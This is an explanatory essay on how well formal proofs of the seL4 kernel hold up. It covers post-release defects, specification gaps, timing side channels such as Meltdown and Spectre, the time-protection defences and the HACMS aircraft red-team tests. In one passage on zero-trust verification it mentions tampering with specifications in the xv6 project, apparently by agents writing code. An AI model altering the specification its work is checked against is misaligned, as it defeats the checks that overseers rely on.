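According to the release notes for seL4 16.0.0, proofs of the mixed-criticality version also exposed a number of the issues fixed in that release, but the notes do not identify which ones. One of the fixes for this version added a missing check on the queues of waiting threads when virtual processors were in use on Arm. An earlier fix, in 14.0.0, dealt with threads that could be both blocked and in the queue for more processor time, a contradictory state of the kind that invariants exclude. The notes do not record whether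 a proof led to that discovery.

These findings are smaller than those of the original C proof in 2009, but they suggest that the configurations not yet proved contain undiscovered faults. The multicore versions are an obvious place to expect them, since the notes for 14.0.0 mention fixes for several multicore bugs without describing them.

### The 2026 audit

Version 17.0.0 came out in the months after the seL4 Summit of September 2026. The seL4 Foundation announced that the release focused on fixing unverified configurations and auditing the code in verified configurations that the proofs do not cover. It thanked Anthropic, the company behind Claude, for constructive and usable reports of "a number of these issues". In the announcement, the Foundation did not say how many issues Anthropic reported or how Anthropic found them. Anthropic could plausibly have used AI, since *Lessons from 59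 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes an AI-assisted search of Linux at Microsoft in the same autumn.

The announcement describes all of this work as outside the scope of the proofs and reports no defect in proved code. If that is right, an audit by outsiders has left the verified code's record since 2009 intact. But the announcement comes from the organisation that promotes the kernel, and the audit focused on the parts without proofs, so it did little to test the proved code.

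At the same time, the Foundation released a new version of the Microkit, another trusted component, that also contained security fixes. A mistake in the Microkit can matter as much as one in the kernel, because its tools determine which capabilities each component receives.

### Did the proofs hold, or were users exposed?

On a favourable reading of these defects, the proofs held and auditors could use them to decide where to look. The critical faults were all in unverified configurations or in operations listed among the published assumptions. Linux has no comparable list of assumptions, so its auditors have to treat all kernel-mode code as suspect.

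The list attracted outside reviewers before 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined TLB code in seL4 and reported two potential problems, neither of which had caused harm. The developers addressed both in version 13.0.0. In one, the kernel used instructions documented for one Arm processor on a different model, which seems to have ignored them.

A list of assumptions is useful only if the checks that replace the proofs are good enough. The Foundation describes the unproved low-level parts of the kernel as thoroughly reviewed by hand, but the reviewers missed the crash on 32-bit Arm. That fault was not fixed until two years after a similar cache fault was found on 64-bit Arm in 2024. A manual review that finds nothing proves no more than the failed attacks that Anderson's panel discussed in 1972.

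The less favourable reading is that users relied on a kernel that could still be crashed. If a machine stops, its owner gains little from knowing that the fault was in an assumption rather than in proved code. In November 2024, a user asked on the developers' mailing list whether a web server demonstration built on seL4 was vulnerable to the two crashes fixed in 13.0.0. Gerwin Klein, who had led the work on the proofs, replied with the affected versions, which for the cache fault were all releases from 5.0.0 until the fix. The user still had to work out whether the demonstration used an affected configuration.

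No reported defect contradicts a theorem, so the record of formal verification is very good. The record is more mixed for the trusted base as a whole, which includes the assembly code, boot code, caches and hardware. For years, a program with enough authority could bring down even the best-verified version of seL4.

The worst defect that the notes for 13.0.0 to 16.0.0 identify in the verified configurations let an attacker stop the machine, whereas in an unverified configuration an attacker could take it over.

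## Does a proved specification say what users need?

A proof of functional correctness shows that a program meets its specification. Few users read the specification. They rely on their own idea of it, which they get from a manual, a summary or the name of the proved property. If that idea is wrong, the program can still fail to do what they expect, even if the proof is correct.

A theorem about lean-zip, a file-compression library that AI agents wrote and proved correct, is a simple example. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes it. For any data d smaller than one gigabyte,

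decompress(compress(d)) = d.

Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy this theorem without compressing anything. The library does compress files, and it has further proofs about the compression method, but this theorem alone does not guarantee a smaller file.

### What the manual promises and the proofs leave out

Programmers who write software for seL4 learn what each system call does from a reference manual in English. The refinement proofs connect the kernel's C code to the abstract specification, not to the manual. Sison (2026) says in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that nobody had proved that the abstract specification provides the behaviour the manual describes. He calls this the kernel–userland gap, where userland means the ordinary programs outside the kernel.

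The abstract specification is rather like a program that handles a request, chooses the next thread and resumes it. The seL4 team proved that these steps never crash and that they preserve the kernel's invariants, but this does not imply that a program waiting for a message will get the right one. The security theorems do not imply it either, because they only limit what may happen. A kernel that never delivered any message would satisfy both integrity and confidentiality.

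The missing theorems have a standard form, called a Hoare triple:

{P} f {Q}

Here f is a system call. The precondition P must be true before the call, and the postcondition Q is then true when the call returns. For a call that writes to a file, P might be that the caller has permission to write to the file and that the data are in the caller's own memory. Q might be that the file contains the data and that nothing else the caller can see has changed. A programmer who has made sure that P is true can rely on Q without knowing how the kernel works.

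The gap became a practical problem when researchers began to verify programs that run on seL4. One group verified the main loop of the Microkit library, which waits for messages and passes them to the rest of the program. Their proof assumed unproved Hoare triples for the system calls. According to the seL4 Summit abstract, Galois likewise had to replace the system calls with minimally specified stand-ins when it verified its network driver. If the kernel behaved differently from these assumptions, both proofs would still be valid but would not apply to the real machine.

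### A call that returns only after another program acts

Sison's main example is seL4_Recv, the call a program uses to wait for a signal. If a signal has already arrived when program A makes this call, the kernel returns at once with a number identifying the signal's source. If not, the kernel blocks A and runs other programs. A's call returns only after another program, B, has called seL4_Signal.

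In the blocking case, the kernel runs more than once before A's call returns. It runs once to block A and once to handle B's signal, and in between it may handle any number of system calls and interrupts unrelated to A or B. A triple about a single run therefore isn't enough, so Sison combines three triples. P(A) and Q(A) are the precondition and postcondition of A's call, and P′(B) and Q′(B) are those of B's. W(A) means that A is waiting and that the rest of the state it relies on is intact.

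1. {P(A)} A's receive call {W(A) and P′(B)}
2. {W(A) and P′(B)} any unrelated activity in the kernel {W(A) and P′(B)}
3. {W(A) and P′(B)} B's signal {Q(A) and Q′(B)}

Each line ends with the condition the next one needs. Together they give {P(A)} seL4_Recv {Q(A)}, which is all A's programmer has to know.

The middle line must hold for every possible sequence of unrelated events, and whether it does depends on which programs hold which capabilities. If a third program could change A's memory mappings, it might do so while A was waiting, and the postcondition could be false when A resumed. In a properly built Microkit system, no program has the capabilities to change most of another program's state, so the result will cover these systems rather than every possible use of seL4. Sison adds that if the middle line could not be proved even for these systems, the kernel would be incorrect.

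By July 2026, his group had proved that when the kernel handles the receive call, it leaves most of the state that A relies on unchanged. They had also proved that it returns the expected number if a signal is waiting, and correctly updates its record of who is waiting if none is. The group was still working on the steps that choose and resume a thread, and on combining the triples. Sison describes the proofs as "almost complete for some motivating cases" and plans to cover other calls later, starting with those the Microkit uses. He knows of no earlier kernel verification that proved such a triple for a call that waits for another program. The closest was a proof about a CertiKOS call that waits for input or output.

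None of this suggests that the receive call is faulty. Programs have used it for years, and a kernel that lost signals would soon cause visible failures. But the evidence that it works comes from use and testing, which the proofs were supposed to improve on.

### A theorem that few systems could use

seL4's confidentiality theorem had a different problem. Until 2026, it depended on the single schedule that developers compiled into the kernel. Klein, Kolanski and Zupancic (2025), in *Runtime Domain Schedules*, call this a stop-gap. A customer had asked for a separation kernel with static scheduling, and that request shaped both the scheduler and the theorem. The specification gave this customer what it needed.

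seL4's static scheduler suited few users. Changing the schedule required a new kernel binary, so a supplier could not deliver one verified binary and let each customer set the schedule. An aircraft could not have one schedule for flight and another for the ground. The scheduler's purpose was also unclear. In July 2022, a developer on the seL4 mailing list (2022) asked which leaks it prevented, because the documentation mentioned only "certain" kinds. Gerwin Klein had warned earlier in the discussion that it might be the wrong tool because it was "fully compile-time static".

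Version 15.0.0, released in March 2026, replaced the compiled-in schedule with a table that a program can fill in while the system runs. Each entry contains a domain, which is a group of programs that share a turn, and the length of the turn in timer ticks. An entry of two zeros marks the end of a schedule. Suppose the table looks like this:

| Entry | Domain | Ticks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500 |
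| 1 | 2 | 500 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The kernel also stores the number of the entry where the current schedule starts. If this number is 0, the two domains alternate in long turns. When a program changes it to 3, the kernel switches to short turns immediately. The kernel rejects a starting entry that is an end marker, so the schedule can never be empty.

A program needs the domain capability to change the table or the starting entry, and the confidentiality proof assumes that no program still has it. A system can meet this condition by setting its schedule at start-up and then deleting the capability. An aircraft that changes schedules in flight cannot meet it, because some control program has to keep the capability. That program could leak information by changing when the others run, so anyone who builds such a system will have to examine the control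 program separately.

### Where people have found bugs in verified software

seL4 is one kernel, and its developers know it unusually well. A broader test of where verified software fails came from Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several servers keep copies of the same data. For more than eight months, they read the code and documentation, wrote tests, and used a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets and made disk operations fail. They also checked whether a bug in one system was present in the others.

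They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk, and nine of those made servers crash or hang. One bug in this layer, in Verdi, let a user hide extra commands in a request by including line breaks, which the server used to separate commands.

Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's servers recognised repeated requests and executed each one only once, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines of code, and the system still passed verification. In Chapar, a check on a client program only repeated a condition that the program had just tested, so the check could never fail.

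The other three bugs were in the verification tools. When IronFleet's prover crashed, the build program misread the output and reported success, even for a program that asserted something false.

The researchers searched the verified systems for mistakes in the protocols that keep the copies consistent, which are hard to get right, and found none. Over one year, users of four unverified systems reported 12 such mistakes. The two groups of systems are too different to compare totals, but the result makes sense, because a bug in verified code can survive only if the specification or a tool has a matching mistake.

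*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes a similar pattern in two partly verified cryptographic libraries. Of the 13 vulnerabilities it reports, nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, and four were in specifications and proofs. The specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on encryption keys, had a wrong constant and lacked a step of the calculation.

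Bhargavan, one of the makers of these libraries, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, the main library. *Cryspen Series* (2026), by Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, reports three in reply. Bhargavan also reports that the developers of HACL*, an older library used by Firefox and Linux, twice in nine years found errors in the specifications and had to change the code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the unverified supporting code. Bhargavan and Kobeissi are on opposite sides of a public dispute, but both accounts put most of the bugs in unverified code and some in specifications.

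An AI agent ran more than 105 million automated tests on lean-zip. It found no memory errors in the verified code, one in the software that runs Lean programs, and a crash in a file reader about which no theorems had been proved.

| Study | Unverified code | Specifications | Proofs or tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca and colleagues | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Kobeissi | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| kirancodes.me | 2 | 0 | 0 |

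Specifications account for 5 of these 31 bugs. The share probably understates the problem, because people look for bugs mainly by making programs fail. The tests of lean-zip targeted crashes and memory errors, so they could not have revealed that a theorem was too weak.

### A correct kernel with a wrong permission list

The last specification in a system is usually the policy its builder writes, which lists what each program may do. seL4's security theorems guarantee that no program can change or learn anything without authorisation. But a program is authorised to do whatever the policy allows, even if nobody intended to allow it.

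Suppose a developer building a payment terminal accidentally gives the network component access to the memory where the card reader puts its data. The system's setup tool creates this access exactly as described, and the kernel then allows every read. An attacker who takes over the network component gets the card numbers, even though all the theorems are still true.

Unnecessary permissions are easy to miss. If a program lacks a permission it needs, it stops working and someone notices, but an unnecessary permission has no visible effect until an attacker uses it. A misunderstanding about units can also go unnoticed. In release 15.0.0, the seL4 Foundation changed the unit for the length of turns in the mixed-criticality version from microseconds to timer ticks. If a builder copied the old numbers, the kernel would enforce turns of the wrong length.

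Anjana Rajan of Atalanta put the general point to the seL4 Summit in September 2026: "local correctness does not translate to system reliability".

### How to check a specification

One remedy is to prove theorems about the specification itself, as the seL4 team did for integrity and Sison is doing for system calls. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single request could bring the counter to any value, which exposed the missing rule about repeated requests. But someone has to think of the right property to prove, and its formal statement is another specification that may be wrong. Sison's triples, for instance, depend on people translating the manual's English correctly.

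Letting a prover try to refute the specification also helps. In *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents write verified software, people reviewed 2,705 specifications. The agents could also submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, or that the reference code violated it. These proofs exposed several errors that the reviewers had missed. However, this check usually misses a specification that is too weak, because the reference code satisfies it.

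Testing can find some weak specifications. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that damages the code at random and checks whether verification still succeeds. If it does, the specification allows what the damaged code does. The tool needed an average of 18 attempts to rediscover the IronFleet problem in one function and 8,015 in another. It cannot find a requirement that is missing from both the code and the specification. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) describes comparing a specification with records of what the real system did. The comparison exposed errors in both the specification and the system, including some only in the specification, but this method covers only recorded behaviour.

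Additional readers can also check a specification. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project where AI agents write all the code and proofs. A person checks whether each specification expresses the intention, while other agents search for counterexamples. The agents writing the code then cannot change the specification. This prevents the kind of tampering that occurred in the xv6 project, but Philipp points out that "a wrong specification can be frozen". The project's agents also write most checkers twice, in two languages. Since the second specification follows the first line by line, a misunderstanding in the first is likely to end up in both.

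Readers may also disagree about what counts as an error. IronFleet's developers knew that their specification did not cover repeated requests, but they considered this outside the property they had promised and thought an application could handle repeats itself. Fonseca and colleagues considered it a bug because most applications would expect the protection. The developers added a comment to the source code stating this limit, but users who don't read it may still expect the protection.

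## Why did the proofs not stop timing attacks?

seL4's confidentiality theorem does not cover timing channels, which let programs pass on or steal information through how long operations take. In January 2018, the Meltdown and Spectre attacks showed that such channels threatened ordinary computers.

### How one program's memory use slows down another

A toy cache holds up to four pieces of recently used data. Reading a piece from the cache takes 5 processor cycles, and reading it from main memory takes 100.

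A hostile program, the Trojan, knows a secret number s between 0 and 4 and wants to send it to another program, the spy. They take turns on one processor core. They share no memory, and the kernel allows no messages between them. Suppose the secret is 3:

1. The spy reads four pieces of its own data, which fill the cache.
2. The kernel switches to the Trojan, which reads three pieces of its own data. They replace three of the spy's pieces.
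3. The kernel switches back. The spy reads its four pieces again and measures the time. One piece is still in the cache and three are not, so this takes 5 + 3 × 100 = 305 cycles.

In general, the spy's reads take 20 + 95s cycles, so it can calculate s from the time. The page tables do not prevent this because neither program has touched the other's memory.

A program can leak a secret through timing without cooperating with the attacker. In *Time Protection* (2019), Ge, Yarom and colleagues reproduced an attack on the encryption program GnuPG. While GnuPG decrypted a file on one core, a spy on another core watched a small part of the cache that both cores used. GnuPG left a trace there each time it called its squaring function. A long interval between traces meant a 1 in the secret key, and a short one meant a 0.

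Caches are only one source of such channels. A processor also keeps recent page-table entries in the TLB, and its branch predictor records which way a program's recent branches went to predict the next one. Prefetchers load data that a program will probably need soon. All of these speed up programs by relying on what ran before, so they can also reveal it.

### Why the theorem is still true

The confidentiality theorem compares views that contain registers and memory but no cache or clock. The model therefore omits the difference between 20 and 305 cycles in the example. The spy's four pieces of data are the same whether the Trojan sends 0 or 3, so the kernel passes the test.

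Murray and colleagues (2013) acknowledge this limit in *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*. Their model represents time only as a series of timer interrupts. They also assume that programs can obtain information directly only from the registers and memory in the model, which is false for a spy program that reads the processor's cycle counter. Five years before Meltdown, they wrote that timing channels through shared caches "certainly exist" in seL4 and that builders would have to deal with them by other means. They also described how a program could delay the start of the next program's turn by making a system call just before its own turn ended.

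The proof was thorough within its model. It uncovered leaks through the kernel's own records, including some that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. But more work on the same proof could not have uncovered a cache channel, because the model did not include caches.

### What Meltdown and Spectre broke

Both attacks exploit speculation. To save time, a processor executes some instructions before checking whether the program needs them or has permission for them. If the instructions should not have run, the processor discards their results, and the registers and memory end up correct. But the instructions may already have changed the cache, and an attacker can detect the change by timing.

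Meltdown let programs read the kernel's memory. Operating systems commonly mapped that memory in every program's page table and relied on a permission bit to block access. On vulnerable processors, a program could speculatively read kernel memory despite that bit and use the value to choose which cache line to load. The processor then discarded the value, but the program could recover it by checking which line had become fast to read.

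A Spectre attack misleads the branch predictor so that the processor speculatively executes instructions in the victim's code that it would normally skip. For example, a system call may check an address before reading from it, but the processor may predict that the address will pass and read from it before the check is complete. The code contains the check its specification requires, yet any secret it read has already left a trace in the cache. In *Impact of Spectre* (2018), Rueegsegger reported that Muen, another separation kernel, was affected at a similar memory access that followed a range check.

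seL4 was vulnerable to Meltdown on 64-bit Intel-type processors. Its developers released a fix in April 2018, as *seL4 Version 9.0.0 Release* (2018) describes. While an ordinary program runs, its page table now contains only a small window of kernel memory, which the processor needs to enter and leave the kernel. The rest of the kernel is in a separate page table, out of reach of speculative reads. Builders can turn this protection off if their hardware does not need it.

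The same release protected the kernel against Spectre, but according to its notes, programs could still use Spectre against each other. Two build options reduce that risk by clearing parts of the branch predictor's records at each switch between programs. The seL4 project's release list marks the Meltdown and Spectre defences as unverified.

Separate page tables were a fairly complete defense against Meltdown, but Spectre was harder to prevent. In a message that van Gelderen (2018) quotes in *x86 kernel address space side channels*, Alex Elsayed pointed out that some forms of Spectre needed little more than the branch predictor, whose records software could not reliably clear.

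Neither attack contradicted a theorem about seL4. No confidentiality proof exists for Intel-type processors, and Meltdown would not have contradicted one, because discarded instructions have no effect in the model. Gernot Heiser (2020) wrote on the seL4 mailing list that verification "has to assume sane behaviour of the hardware". Healthcare Innovation's *Meltdown-Spectre amplifies call for new hardware-software contract* (2018) quotes Intel's statement that the affected devices were "operating as designed". Heiser replied that the manufacturers had written the hardware-software contract themselves and were leaving everyone else to deal with its failings.

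### Partition, flush and wait

Workarounds for single attacks leave systems open to other attacks. Ge and colleagues proposed a general three-part defence called time protection, a set of operating-system measures that stop one program from affecting the timing another can observe. The unit of protection is the domain, a group of programs that the security policy treats as one.

**Partition.** The large caches choose where to store data by its physical address, and the kernel decides which physical addresses each program gets. Pages that compete for the same section of a cache are said to have the same colour. If a cache has size S, a page has size P, and the cache has w possible places for each piece of data, the number of colours is

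S / (w × P).

The second-level cache of the Intel processor in the tests has 256 KiB / (8 × 4 KiB) = 8 colours. If each of two domains gets four colours, neither can push the other's data out of that cache.

The kernel also needs partitioning. A Trojan and a spy with differently coloured memory could still communicate at 395 bits per second, because the Trojan's choice of system calls determined which parts of the kernel were in the cache. Ge and colleagues therefore gave each domain its own copy of the kernel. The copies share only about 9.5 KiB of data per core, and the kernel reads all of it at each switch so that later access times do not depend on earlier activity. Each device interrupt also belongs to one domain, because otherwise a Trojan could set a timer to interrupt the spy's turn.

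The kernel cannot divide the small first-level caches, the TLB or the branch predictor in this way, so it flushes them whenever it switches domains.

Clearing a cache takes longer when a program has changed more of the data in it, because the processor must first write the changes back to memory. A Trojan could therefore send a signal by varying how much data it changes. To prevent this, the kernel starts the next program at a fixed time after the timer interrupt, late enough for even the slowest possible switch to finish.

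In the toy example, the spy now finds an empty cache after every switch. Its reads take 400 cycles whatever the Trojan has done, and its turn always starts on time.

### How much the defence stopped

Ge and colleagues built time protection into an experimental version of seL4 and tested it on an Intel Core i7-4770 and an older Arm Cortex-A9. For each hardware component, they ran a Trojan and a spy and calculated how much information the spy gained from each signal. Random noise can look like a small leak, so they shuffled the measurements 100 times to see how large a leak could appear by chance. A result above that level is evidence of a leak, unless it is below one thousandth of a bit, which their tool cannot resolve.

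The table gives the results in thousandths of a bit per signal, with the noise limit in brackets.

| Component | Intel, before | Intel, after | Arm, before | Arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| First-level instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch predictor, targets | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
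| Branch predictor, history | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | not reported | not reported |

Only the Intel second-level cache still had a detectable leak. Colouring also stopped the attack on GnuPG. These are large improvements, but measurements cannot prove that a leak is absent. Some of the Arm noise limits are higher than the remaining Intel leak, so a leak of similar size could have gone unnoticed on Arm.

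Ge and colleagues ran a set of standard test programs, each with half of the cache colours and taking turns on the processor with an idle domain. The average slowdown was modest, at 3.4 percent on the Intel processor and 1.1 percent on the Arm. The largest slowdowns were 11.1 and 7.1 percent, for programs that depended heavily on the cache.

### Channels that software could not close

The remaining Intel leak came mostly from the data prefetcher. When Ge and colleagues turned the prefetcher off, the leak fell from 50.5 to 6.4 thousandths of a bit, still above the noise limit of 4.1. They suspected the rest came from the instruction prefetcher, which software could not turn off. Flushing every cache on the processor closed the channel but took about 3 percent of each 10-millisecond turn, compared with 0.3 percent for time protection.

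An earlier study, *No Security Without Time Protection* (2018), had found worse problems. Ge, Yarom and Heiser tested three generations of Intel processors and one Arm processor, using every documented means of clearing their state. Each processor still had at least one open channel, and on all four a spy could tell which way a Trojan's last branch had gone.

Intel then changed its microcode in response to Spectre. It withdrew its first update, which had closed only some of the channels. Intel could evidently provide the missing mechanisms when it chose to, since a later update closed every remaining channel the researchers had measured on the two newer Intel processors, although the kernel still had to flush all the caches.

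Cores share the bandwidth of their connections to memory, so a Trojan on one core can slow down a spy on another by using more of it. Mainstream processors could not divide this bandwidth strictly enough, so Ge and colleagues excluded the channel and limited their claims to two situations. In the first, the aim is to confine a Trojan, and only one domain may run at a time, even on a multicore machine. In the second, a cloud data centre, customers can communicate with the outside world anyway, so the defence tries only to stop one customer from spying on an unwitting neighbour. Ge and colleagues knew of no such attack through the memory connections.

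Many processors also run two threads at once on a single core. These threads share nearly everything in the core, and the kernel never switches between them, so it has no chance to clear what they share. Both threads must therefore belong to the same domain.

### A contract that mentions timing

Programmers rely on a processor's instruction set, which specifies how each instruction changes registers and memory. It says nothing about timing, so manufacturers are free to add caches and predictors without telling anyone how they work. Ge, Yarom and Heiser proposed an additional contract with three main requirements:

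- The operating system must be able to partition or reset every hardware feature that domains share.
- If programs use a feature at the same time, the operating system must be able to partition it, because a reset would come too late.
- If a feature finds its data by virtual address alone, programs must not use it at the same time, and the operating system must be able to reset it.

The contract would not require manufacturers to publish their predictor designs, and it could change between processor generations because only a small part of the operating system would depend on it.

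Researchers could try the idea on RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone may extend. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) introduced fence.t (the "temporal fence"), an instruction that clears the state inside a core.

Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, compared three ways of clearing a processor's internal state, using a simple processor called CVA6. The first cleared the caches, the TLB and the branch predictor. Security tests led them to find more features that could affect timing, such as the pseudo-random number generator that decides which cache line to replace, and the second version cleared these as well. The third cleared everything in the core except a short list of registers that programs need. It was the most effective, since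 the designers no longer had to think of every possible channel.

The fence takes about 3,000 cycles if the cache passes every change on to memory immediately, and about 21,000 if the cache keeps changes until later, because the processor must first write them out. At a billion cycles per second and 1,000 switches per second, that is 0.3 or 2.1 percent of the processor's time. The extra circuits enlarge the chip by 0.13 percent.

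Faster processors are harder to clear. Many of them map a program's registers onto a larger set of physical ones and keep a table of where each register is. This table affects timing, so the fence should erase it, but doing so would lose the program's data. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) solves this on the OpenC910, a commercial out-of-order processor, by having the kernel save the registers to memory, clear the core and then reload them. The processor already had all but one of the instructions this required. The average slowdown was 1.0 percent.

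The OpenC910 tests measured three components, and none showed a leak afterwards. The conclusion that the fence closes all channels inside the core rests on its design as well as on these tests. Both processors ran on programmable test chips at 50 MHz, with experimental versions of seL4 that have no proofs.

In 2020, Heiser expected the RISC-V Foundation to discuss concrete proposals within months. Six years later, Sison still said that modern hardware lacked at least some of the necessary features. Cheshire, a RISC-V research design from ETH Zürich, is the platform that has them all. It has a built-in way to wait until a fixed time, a large cache whose partitions the kernel can resize and flush separately, and the fence.t instruction.

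### Where the proof of time protection stood in 2026

*Stop the Leaks!* (Heiser, 2018) explains how to prove that seL4 prevents timing channels using ordinary statements about what the code does, without a precise model of how long every instruction takes. The model needs to show only which hardware state a program's actions can change, and the kernel must then partition or reset that state. The kernel must also wait during each switch, which the model can represent with just a clock that counts upwards. If a switch begins at time T and can take at most W, the proof must show that the kernel's waiting loop ends as soon as the clock reaches T + W.

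However, the channel reopens if any switch takes longer than W. On the OpenC910, the researchers set W to 15,000 cycles because that was enough in all their experiments, which is weaker evidence than an analysis of every possible switch.

The proof also depends on the hardware contract. On older processors, the kernel can imitate some flushes by loading other data until the old data are gone. Sison's group found that this was infeasible to verify, because whether the old data are gone depends on exactly how the cache chooses what to replace. A flush instruction with a clear specification removes the problem.

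*Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) reports the group's progress up to June. The group had published a formal definition of time protection in 2023, and next had to prove that when the kernel works for one domain, it touches only that domain's memory. The group first made the abstract specification record every address the kernel touched. This broke the existing proofs in many places, and more than 685 repairs remained even after the group had made some. The group then switched to proving an invariant, that the kernel's references never point outside a fixed set of addresses. Its proof for the abstract specification was still in progress.

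The proof must then cover the C code, which touches addresses that do not appear in the abstract specification, so the existing refinement proof is not enough. Liang began to extend that refinement proof in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (2025).

These proofs are for domains that may not communicate at all. One-way communication is harder. Suppose S may send data to T through a page of shared memory, but T may send nothing back. When T reads the page, it can push other parts of the page out of the cache, and S can detect that its own accesses have become slower. T can send a signal to S just by reading. The kernel can prevent this by copying the data, which is slow, or by reserving cache colours for shared pages, which wastes space. The group is now using Cheshire's partitioned cache, where the kernel can flush just the shared part.

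### Proving that a processor keeps its promise

Even a finished proof about seL4 would assume that fence.t clears everything it should. Removing that assumption requires verifying the processor. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) proves a related property for a small processor with branch prediction, interrupts and I/O.

The proofs started from a leakage contract, which lists the events in a program that may affect timing. A common contract for encryption software lists three: the direction of each branch, the address of each memory access, and the inputs of instructions whose duration varies. Programmers must keep secrets out of all three.

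Under the theorem, if these events are the same for any two secrets, an observer who watches the processor on every clock cycle also sees the same thing for both. The theorem doesn't require each instruction to take a fixed amount of time. For example, a multiplier may finish early when one input is zero, provided that the contract specifies this. Lau and colleagues combined the theorem with a proof about an encryption program, Salsa20, to obtain a single result about the program running on the circuit.

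Such contracts have been wrong before. HACL*, the verified encryption library, assumes that multiplying integers always takes the same time, which is false on some Arm and older Intel-type processors. A proof about the circuit would expose such an error.

The leakage contract in *Granite* protects only programs that cooperate. A Trojan can leak a secret by using it to choose a memory address, because the contract allows addresses to affect timing. Time protection does not depend on cooperation, so it can also confine hostile programs. Combining the two would require a proof that fence.t resets the processor's state. The processor in *Granite* is also far simpler than a commercial one, with a minimal instruction set and a single thread. The theorem does not cover power consumption.

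### Channels outside the model

A confidentiality proof covers only the channels in its model, and an attacker can use any other. Adding time to the model would close a large gap, but an attacker might then measure power consumption or use the connections between cores. Murray and colleagues gave an example unrelated to time. If someone moves seL4 to a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads or clears, one program could leave data there for the next, and the theorem could still be true. The register defect the developers fixed in July 2026 was similar.

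The main defence of seL4, which follows from the seL4 Foundation's list of assumptions, is that integrity holds even if the model omits some channels. A spy that times its own reads gains information, but it cannot use the cache to change another program's memory or give itself new capabilities. This is a substantial protection for a machine such as an autonomous aircraft, where the worst outcome is an attacker taking over the controls. Meltdown and Spectre left this protection intact.

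The reply has two limits. First, Heiser counted slowing down another program as an integrity violation in a 2018 talk, and a controller that misses its deadline can be dangerous even if its memory is intact. Second, stolen information can give an attacker new powers. For example, an attacker who learns a signing key through the cache can forge commands that other programs will accept, and the kernel will deliver them because the policy allows it.

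## How have verified kernels fared against attackers?

The main field test of seL4 was on aircraft, where the worst outcome is a hijacking. From 2012 to 2017, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles using formal methods, and professional attackers then tried to break in.

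### Two aircraft and a team of attackers

Two of the vehicles, a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, ended up with seL4. The Little Bird is a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Each vehicle had a flight computer to keep it in the air and a mission computer to communicate with the ground and run a camera.

Only the mission computers ran seL4. The helicopter's flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without comparable proofs, because its hardware required it. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) explains that the builders accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

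The attackers in the test, known as the Red Team, knew more about their target than almost any real attacker would. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), they had six weeks for an assessment, with all the source code and design documents but no physical access to the vehicles. Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, adds that they sat in on design meetings.

The attackers had little trouble with the original software. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it stop responding to its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. They broke into the helicopter's software within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory errors in third-party components, and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

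### Moving the helicopter onto seL4

The helicopter's original mission software was 87,000 lines of C++ running on Linux. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a simplified version of the conversion. Boeing's engineers first put the whole system into one virtual machine on seL4. This added no security, because an intruder could still reach everything inside that machine. They then split the system into separate virtual machines for the camera and ground communication, and moved the network connection into its own component.

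Finally, they rewrote the communication, encryption and mission-management software in a language that rules out memory errors, as small programs running directly on seL4. The camera software stayed on Linux. Commands from the ground could reach the flight computer only through the encryption component, which discarded any that lacked valid authentication.

### What the attackers achieved afterwards

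At the end of the first phase, the Red Team failed to break into the rebuilt quadcopter by radio. The quadcopter did not yet run seL4, so this result is evidence for authentication and memory-safe code rather than for seL4. According to the *SMACCM* project page of Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the builders added a mission computer with seL4 in time for a demonstration in August 2015.

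The second phase tested the kernel's isolation. The Red Team received root access (full administrator rights) inside the Linux virtual machine, as if an earlier attack had succeeded, and could run any code there. In six weeks, they failed to escape the virtual machine or disrupt the vehicles' operation. In one test, they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying. The attack completely disabled the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

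In February 2017, the helicopter flew under attack with a safety pilot aboard. One attack came from a virus on a USB device plugged into the port where the helicopter stores its flight data. Another came from rogue camera software that tried to change the route and take the helicopter out of its permitted area. Neither attack affected the safety of the flight.

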